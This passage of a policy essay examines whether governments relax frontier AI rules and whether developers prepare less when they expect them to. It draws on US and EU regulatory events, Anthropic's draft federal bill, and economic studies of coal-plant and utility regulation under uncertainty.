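The White House has moved less, but in the same direction. Its new "Super Intelligence Force" has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, Hashim and colleagues report. The same administration revoked Biden's reporting duty on its first day, so a change of president does not explain the shift. The audits are still voluntary, as the administration's earlier stance would suggest.

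Ordinary disagreement also explains part of the turn. Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice, as Lau and colleagues report. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if development slows. He thinks an AI bill could probably pass the Senate, but not by enough to override a veto.

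The year's record counts against the investment view but doesn't refute it. Most of the strong measures are still bills, and the enacted ones let companies keep their models running. The SAFE AI Act would go further by letting the government limit how fast a developer's capabilities may grow, or how much it puts into building new models, and require meaningful human oversight, which could in effect rule out fully automated AI research. Such limits could leave expensive data centres idle, the situation in which sunk investment should tempt a government to relent. Most of the bill's provisions would not take effect for 18 months, and the Illinois audits are more than a year away, so legislators can vote for strict rules well before they face the consequences. If the investment view is right, the pressure on them will come in 2028.

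Frontier developers have joined the calls for binding rules. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI have asked for standards that would keep people in control as AI advances. Anthropic has gone further and circulated a draft federal law among members of Congress (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). The draft would require the largest developers to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. It would also require outside evaluators to report any imminent severe risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours.

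Anthropic's draft also limits what the government could do. Only the Commerce Department could try to block a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge. The risk would have to be near-term and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. It would also have to threaten more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

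Such limits make more sense for a company that expects governments to demand more now that it has invested, as telephone companies feared, than for one that expects them to relax their rules. Anthropic may also sincerely want the testing duties, and a single national rule would be simpler to follow than several state ones. Whatever its motives, its draft would bind the government at least as firmly against tightening the rules as against relaxing them.

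### Everyday uses and frontier models

The two outright postponements, in Europe and Colorado, both concern everyday uses of AI, such as hiring software and credit scoring, and thousands of ordinary businesses would have had to comply. Those businesses are scattered and often small, and the guidance they were waiting for arrived late. Frontier developers are few, rich and well staffed, and the rules for them mostly require reports and tests that the larger companies already carry out in some form. Legislators who postponed rules for everyday uses won't necessarily postpone rules for frontier developers, and in Europe they didn't.

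Frontier rules have weakened in other ways. Trump revoked Biden's executive order, Britain never wrote its bill, and New York removed the release ban from its bill before signing it. No government in these cases announced a detailed frontier rule, watched companies sink money or skip preparation, and then relaxed it for that reason. The table lists the cases and includes the White House's turn toward testing because the same people made it.

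| Case | Who set it and who changed it | Money and news in between | Reason given | View that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on high-risk uses (everyday), delayed by 12 to 16 months | Same institutions, but a new Parliament and Commission | No clear private investment at stake; standards and national authorities late | Companies lacked standards and guidance | Late preparation by public bodies, with industry pressure; perhaps present bias |
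| EU duties on general-purpose models (frontier), kept | Same institutions, which left them unchanged | Record investment; agents entered outside systems | None needed | No reversal; enforcement so far consistent with learning |
| British frontier bill, promised in 2024 and not introduced | Same party | New US administration; investment that ministers hoped for | Ministers wanted a broader bill | Rivalry |
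| New York's RAISE Act (frontier), softened before signature | Legislature passed it; governor sought changes | Little time to invest in reliance on it; California passed SB 53 | Common standard with California | Disagreement and industry power |
| Colorado's AI law (everyday), postponed and then replaced | Same governor and party | Businesses complained of costs | The law needed fixing first | Disagreement that the governor had stated from the start |
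| Illinois's SB 315 (frontier), new audits from 2028 | New rule | Record investment | Oversight of the most powerful models | No reversal to explain |
| White House policy (frontier), from hands-off to voluntary tests and audits | Same administration | Record investment; models skilled at hacking, then the incidents | Security | Learning |

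## Whether developers act on expected relaxation

Time inconsistency does harm when firms expect a rule to be relaxed and so prepare less for it. Governments have so far shown little sign of dropping a detailed frontier rule because developers weren't ready, but developers may still expect them to, and may be holding back safety preparation for that reason. The public would then lose protection even if the expectation turned out to be wrong. If the effect of expected relaxation on preparation, the term ∂X₁/∂π₂ in the worked model, is close to zero, developers prepare about as well whether or not the rule binds the government, and the argument for an insulated regulator loses its main support.

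The effect of expected relaxation on developers is hard to measure because nobody can observe what a company expects officials to do. An unprepared company looks the same whether it expects officials to relax the rule or is struggling to comply. A convincing study therefore needs two groups of similar firms that have different reasons to believe a rule will hold, and the difference must not come from the firms' own plans. The groups should have behaved alike under earlier rules. It also helps if the doubt eventually ends, because firms that were only waiting should then catch up, while firms that couldn't afford to comply will not.

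### Coal plants waiting for a court

American power stations offer such a comparison. In 2005 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) announced the Clean Air Interstate Rule. From 2010, coal plants in much of the eastern United States would have to give up two pollution permits instead of one for each ton of sulphur dioxide they emitted. Florida, Minnesota and Texas, on the edge of the region, argued in court that their plants did too little damage downwind to be included. In December 2008 the court kept Florida and Texas in the programme and let Minnesota out. *Waiting on the Courts* (Dorsey 2017) compares plants in the three states with plants elsewhere under the rule, whose owners had less reason to doubt that it would apply to them.

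Owners could comply by installing a scrubber, which removes the sulphur from a plant's exhaust gases. A scrubber is expensive and takes a year or two to install, and the owner can't get the money back. Owners could instead buy permits or cleaner coal, which cost more in the long run but left them free to change course. Among units with no scrubber in 2004, those in the three states were 12 percentage points less likely than the others to have one by 2009. In 2010, about when scrubbers ordered after the ruling would have been ready, units in Florida and Texas were more likely than the others to install one. None of the nine Minnesota units that still lacked a scrubber installed one that year.

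Dorsey's checks make it unlikely that the states that sued were simply the ones whose plant owners disliked cutting pollution. Plants in the three states had responded to an earlier sulphur programme much as other plants did. The gap in emissions also appears when he compares only plants whose owners operated both inside and outside the three states. Plants in the three states started out cleaner, so they had less to cut, but the gap remains when he matches them with plants of similar age and emissions. The evidence on scrubbers is thinner because it rests on 54 units in the three states, so a gap of 12 percentage points amounts to six or seven scrubbers.

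Dorsey's estimate of how much the uncertainty added to compliance costs fell from $386 million in a January 2017 draft to $252 million in April. The April figure was a net one. Plants in Florida and Texas had spent $333 million on permits they would not have needed if they had installed scrubbers earlier, while plants in Minnesota had saved $81 million by not buying equipment they turned out not to need. The published version, *Waiting for the Courts* (2019), puts the extra cost at $124 million and finds that plants facing more uncertainty cut pollution by 13% less. The published figures are the ones to use, but the cost estimate is rough, since it fell by two thirds between versions.

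Some of the plants belonged to regulated monopolies, which could recover the cost of a scrubber from their customers. In the April draft, uncertainty raised emission rates about three times as much at plants that sold power in a competitive market as at the regulated plants. AI developers have no guaranteed return on safety preparation, so they resemble the competitive plants.

These results show that firms put off costly preparation when a rule becomes less certain. But doubt about a court's decision differs from doubt about a government's resolve. The judges had to decide whether smoke from Texas harmed people in other states, and the number of scrubbers in Texas made no difference to the answer. A plant that stayed unprepared therefore gained only time. A large developer in the worked model also gains a looser rule, because its lack of preparation makes the government give way. This should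 make developers hold back more than the coal plants did. The plants could also wait for the court to rule and then act, whereas no particular date settles whether a government will keep enforcing a rule.

### Doubt about the government itself

In 2012 the EPA completed a rule on mercury and other toxic emissions from coal plants, with a deadline that it extended to 2016 for many of them. *Policy Uncertainty in the Market for Coal Electricity* (Gowrisankaran, Langer and Zhang, 2024) uses owners' decisions to close plants or buy equipment to estimate how likely they thought enforcement was. Some states already had mercury rules that few people doubted, so plants there showed how owners act when they are sure of a rule. The paper compares these plants with those that faced only the federal rule, allowing for other differences. It estimates that owners put the chance of enforcement at 100% in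 2012, 43% in 2014 and almost 100% again in 2015.

The doubt came partly from lawsuits and partly from the possibility that a new administration would change course. The rule stayed in place throughout, so firms' confidence in a rule can fall by more than half within two years without a repeal. Firms might still prepare after such a drop. With the worked model's invented payoffs, a developer prepares as long as it puts the chance of enforcement above about 29%.

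Owners trusted the state rules more because legislatures had passed them or because state agencies had negotiated them with the owners of large plants, which led to fewer lawsuits. Developers helped draft the EU's code of practice, which may have a similar effect.

Gowrisankaran and colleagues also found that settling the question earlier would have increased pollution. Suppose a plant will earn $50 million if it stays open, but there is an even chance that the rule survives and the plant must buy $200 million of equipment. If the owner has to decide before knowing, staying open loses $50 million on average, so the plant closes. If the owner knows first, the plant closes only when the rule survives. Many coal plants were in this position, so an answer in 2012 would have kept more of them open. Their owners would have gained $1.39 billion, and the extra pollution would have cost between $0.65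 billion and $1.78 billion.

This compares getting an answer early with getting it late, whatever the answer is, so it doesn't measure the value of a promise to enforce. If closures had been unlikely, early certainty would have reduced pollution. Frontier developers are not about to close, so they probably fit that case, although one of them might leave a small market rather than comply there.

A 2012 study by Kira Fabrizio, which Dorsey cites, comes closer to testing the effect of doubt about a government's resolve. Fabrizio found that state requirements to use renewable energy raised investment in it, but by significantly less in states that had previously reversed their regulatory policy. Investors seem to have taken past reversals as a sign that more would follow. The finding doesn't show whether they expected officials to break their word again or expected different officials to win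 office.

Lim and Yurukoglu's *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation* (2018) estimates how much investment in local US electricity networks is lost when regulators can't commit to future prices. Utilities fear that regulators will cut prices once the money is spent, so they invest too little in measures such as burying power lines, and customers have more power cuts.

Lim and Yurukoglu fitted a model of this problem to data from 1990 to 2011, then changed it so that regulators could bind themselves to a rate of return. In *Infrastructure investment and regulation*, their summary for Microeconomic Insights, they report that this change raised the value of the utilities' capital by about 60% and reduced power cuts by 18%. Appointing the most conservative regulators, who care less about keeping prices low, achieved about half as much without any formal commitment. But utilities also wasted more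 electricity under conservative regulators, who monitored them less closely.

The model assumes that regulators cannot bind themselves, so these figures measure how large the problem is if the theory is right. Events in Illinois also fit the theory. In 2011 the state bypassed its usual price-setting process and authorised $2.6 billion of investment by the utility that serves the Chicago area, and investment by Illinois utilities then rose relative to their neighbours'. But a law that authorises spending might have raised investment even if utilities had always trusted their regulators. The study is mostly relevant to AI developers who fear that officials will demand more of them once they have invested, rather than to those who expect a rule to lapse.

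Broader studies of uncertainty find mixed effects on firms. Palikhe, Schaur and Sims (2024), in *Environmental Policy Uncertainty*, find that firms in sensitive industries invest less when more newspaper articles mention both the environment and uncertainty. Gavriilidis, Känzig and colleagues (2026), in *The Macroeconomic Effects of Climate Policy Uncertainty*, find that uncertainty reduces investment and research most at firms with the greatest exposure to climate change. But Wang (2022), in *Climate Policy Uncertainty and Firm Pollutant Emissions*, finds that firms cut toxic emissions and adopt cleaner technology when uncertainty is high.

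One reason may be that uncertainty includes the chance of stricter rules, and firms that fear them have reason to prepare. Wang also finds that polluting firms are more likely to incur EPA penalties in uncertain periods. American AI policy in late 2026 is very uncertain, but much of the uncertainty is about how far the rules will tighten, so a developer could reasonably prepare more.

### Who signed Europe's code of practice

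For frontier developers, the best public record of preparation is the list of companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. Companies that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act, while others have to show this some other way. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that have signed all three chapters, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

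Most of the leading Western developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the best-known did so within weeks of industry's request for a pause. IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* reported that the Commission had turned the request down, though only for the time being. The Decoder's *Meta refuses to sign EU's AI Code of Practice, citing legal uncertainty* reported that Mistral was among the companies that had asked for a two-year delay, and it signed anyway. Lobbying for a delay is therefore weak evidence that a company expects one, since asking is easy and a careful company will prepare in case the answer is no.

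Signing the EU code of practice suggests that developers thought enforcement was possible, but not necessarily likely. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. A smaller fine is worth something only to a company that thinks it might have to pay one. But if signing costs 1 and would save 20 in fines, it pays off when the chance of a fine is above 5%. Signing may also have cost some companies very little. Anthropic, for example, already had a safety policy that went beyond what most laws require.

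Meta's refusal is ambiguous as well. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and asked for more than the Act does. He didn't predict that Europe would back down, and a company that was sure it would had little reason to start a public dispute. But Meta might have been counting on pressure from Washington, and it would have been unlikely to say so.

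Behaviour since then somewhat supports the idea that companies wait for penalties. More than 30 companies still had no detailed summary of their training data when the Commission gained the power to fine providers, a year after the duty to publish one began. There are far fewer frontier developers than that, so most of these companies must be smaller. Some may also have feared that a detailed summary would invite copyright lawsuits.

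Companies don't seem to have taken the delay of the high-risk duties as a sign that the rest of the Act would also be delayed. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that more than 180 organisations had signed a separate code on how to comply with the Act's rules on labelling AI-generated content by the time those rules took effect on 2 August 2026. But labelling costs little compared with securing a frontier model, and most of these organisations are not frontier developers.

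General business surveys of readiness for the AI Act also mostly concern everyday uses, because few of the companies they reach train their own models. Low readiness could mean that companies expected a delay or were waiting for standards. A fall in readiness after legislators had agreed the delay would show only that companies were using the extra time. A useful survey would cover the same companies before and after the Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, and record the start date each was planning for. If the companies that expected a later date before the proposal had also prepared less, they were probably acting on that expectation.

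Public statements are weak evidence of whether AI developers expect rules to be relaxed. A developer that expects a government to give way has no reason to say so, since this would annoy the regulator and might prompt it to act. Power companies have sometimes been frank about how uncertainty affects their plans. In 2015, when opponents of a federal climate rule tried to have it suspended, one group of producers complained that the uncertainty was keeping them from major investments, but that group wanted the rule to survive. Annual reports to investors are more careful, but they usually list new regulation as a risk without estimating how likely enforcement is.

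### The reward for releasing early

Article 111 of the AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when the duties begin, unless their makers change them significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 either way. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the Act, told Soares that hiring software released before 2 December 2027 might stay outside the law indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, expects this to encourage companies to release their riskier systems early, because those would otherwise face the most duties. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, also fears a race to market.

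A race to release systems before the deadline is still a forecast, and if it happened it would be evidence against time inconsistency. Suppose complying would cost a company 20 over a system's life, and finishing the system early costs 5. Finishing early is worthwhile only if the company thinks there is more than a 25% chance that the duties will ever apply. A company that expects legislators to keep postponing the rules has little reason to hurry, so a wave of early releases in late 2027 would suggest that companies expected the deadline to hold. The public could still end up with more unsafe systems, but the cause would be the way legislators wrote the exemption for systems released before the deadline, rather than a lack of resolve.

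Article 111's exemption for high-risk systems covers everyday uses. Frontier developers have a smaller advantage of the same kind. EOC's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* reproduces the Commission's press release on the code, which says that the AI Office can enforce the rules from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for existing ones. A model released in July 2025 therefore faces enforcement a year later than one released the following month. But this only postpones enforcement, and developers replace their best models so often that a July 2025 model will probably matter little by August 2027.

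### Other reasons to prepare, or not to

Late standards explain much of the poor preparation for high-risk duties, but less of what frontier developers did. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, standards for general-purpose models aren't due until August 2027 or later. The code fills the gap until then, so its signatories have less of an excuse than Meta, which didn't sign and has to find its own way to comply. If unclear standards were the main obstacle, preparation should rise when clear guidance arrives, even if nobody changes their mind about enforcement.

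Cost may matter more than expected relaxation for the demanding parts of safety preparation. Anthropic cited the finding that security against the most capable state attackers isn't currently possible. A developer that can't buy such protection will be unprepared whether or not it expects the government to relax its rules. For cheaper measures, we would expect small developers to lag behind rich ones.

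Some developers may also be unsure whether a rule applies to them. For example, legal experts disagreed about whether the Act covers models still in testing. This uncertainty resembles the coal plants' because lawyers and judges can resolve it, and developers may reasonably wait for them to do so.

Good preparation for a rule doesn't prove that a developer expects the rule to stay in force, because developers have other reasons to prepare. If a model causes damage, its developer may have to pay compensation even where no frontier safety rule exists. Business customers may want proof that a model is secure before they buy it, and the security incidents of 2026 gave developers a reason to repair their reputations. Some developers also worry about the risks. Anthropic published its safety policy in 2023, before the EU adopted the AI Act, so fear of European fines can't explain all of developers'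 preparation.

Two of Anthropic's later decisions suggest that the law isn't the main influence on it. Its response to California's SB 53 was thin, and with Europe's fines only months away, it withdrew its pledge to pause. Current rules require little of the leading developers that they wouldn't do anyway, so their response to a change in expected enforcement is probably small. They would gain much more from the relaxation of a rule that delayed releases or required security they don't yet have, and their current behaviour is weak evidence of how they would respond to such a rule.

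### How researchers could test the link

Europe's training-data summaries are a good place to start because anyone can see whether and when a company has published one. Many providers have models from both before and after August 2025. If enforcement drives preparation, they should publish summaries for the newer models around August 2026 and for the older ones around August 2027. If they publish because customers ask or because they believe in openness, the two dates should matter much less. Comparing models from the same company removes differences in wealth and attitude between companies, just as Dorsey's comparison of plants with the same owner did. However, companies may have kept poor records for older models, which would also delay those summaries.

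This would show whether companies respond to penalties. The time-inconsistency argument also depends on whether they respond to news about a government's willingness to use those penalties. To test that, researchers need news that made one duty more or less likely to survive without affecting a similar duty. The table lists three possibilities.

| News | Duty whose prospects changed | Duty for comparison | Main complication |
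|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission proposes delaying the high-risk duties (November 2025) | High-risk duties, less certain | General-purpose model duties, at companies that face both | Late standards slowed the high-risk work anyway |
| Democrats win Congress, and Trahan proposes to let stricter state laws stand (November 2026) | Illinois's yearly audits from 2028, more certain | Incident reports, which the EU requires as well | The White House accord also asks companies to hire auditors |
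| The AI Office imposes a first fine on a developer, if it does | Europe's general-purpose model duties, more certain | Whistleblower protection under California's SB 53 | An accident could cause both the fine and the extra preparation |

The third case may come soon. Before the Commission gained its new powers, researchers and campaigners urged it in a letter to use them, arguing that the law's credibility depends on penalties. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind the letter, expects the first three to six months of enforcement to set the tone for years. If she is right, a fine against one developer by early 2027 should lead the others to prepare more, and they should relax if the Commission lets clear violations pass.

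Safety spending would be the most direct measure of preparation, but developers don't publish comparable figures and could relabel ordinary research as safety work. Researchers could instead track job advertisements for compliance and security staff, contracts with outside evaluators, and how long a developer tests each model before release. Another possible measure is the gap between a model's American and European launch dates, since the model is the same in both places and a developer that expects strict enforcement in Europe should hold it back there for longer. Researchers could track expectations with a newspaper count like the one Palikhe and colleagues built, if they counted news of tightening and relaxation separately.

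The timing of any change matters as much as its size. Developers who look ahead should adjust when the news arrives, long before the duty begins. But such news often leaks. The Commission mentioned its simplification package in July 2025, four months before it proposed the delay, so companies may have slowed down gradually over that period.

Dorsey studied more than a thousand generating units, but there are perhaps a dozen frontier developers. Researchers can partly make up for the small number by tracking many duties at each company over several announcements. They should also publish the dates and measures they will use before looking at the results, because with so few companies some pattern will probably appear around almost any date.
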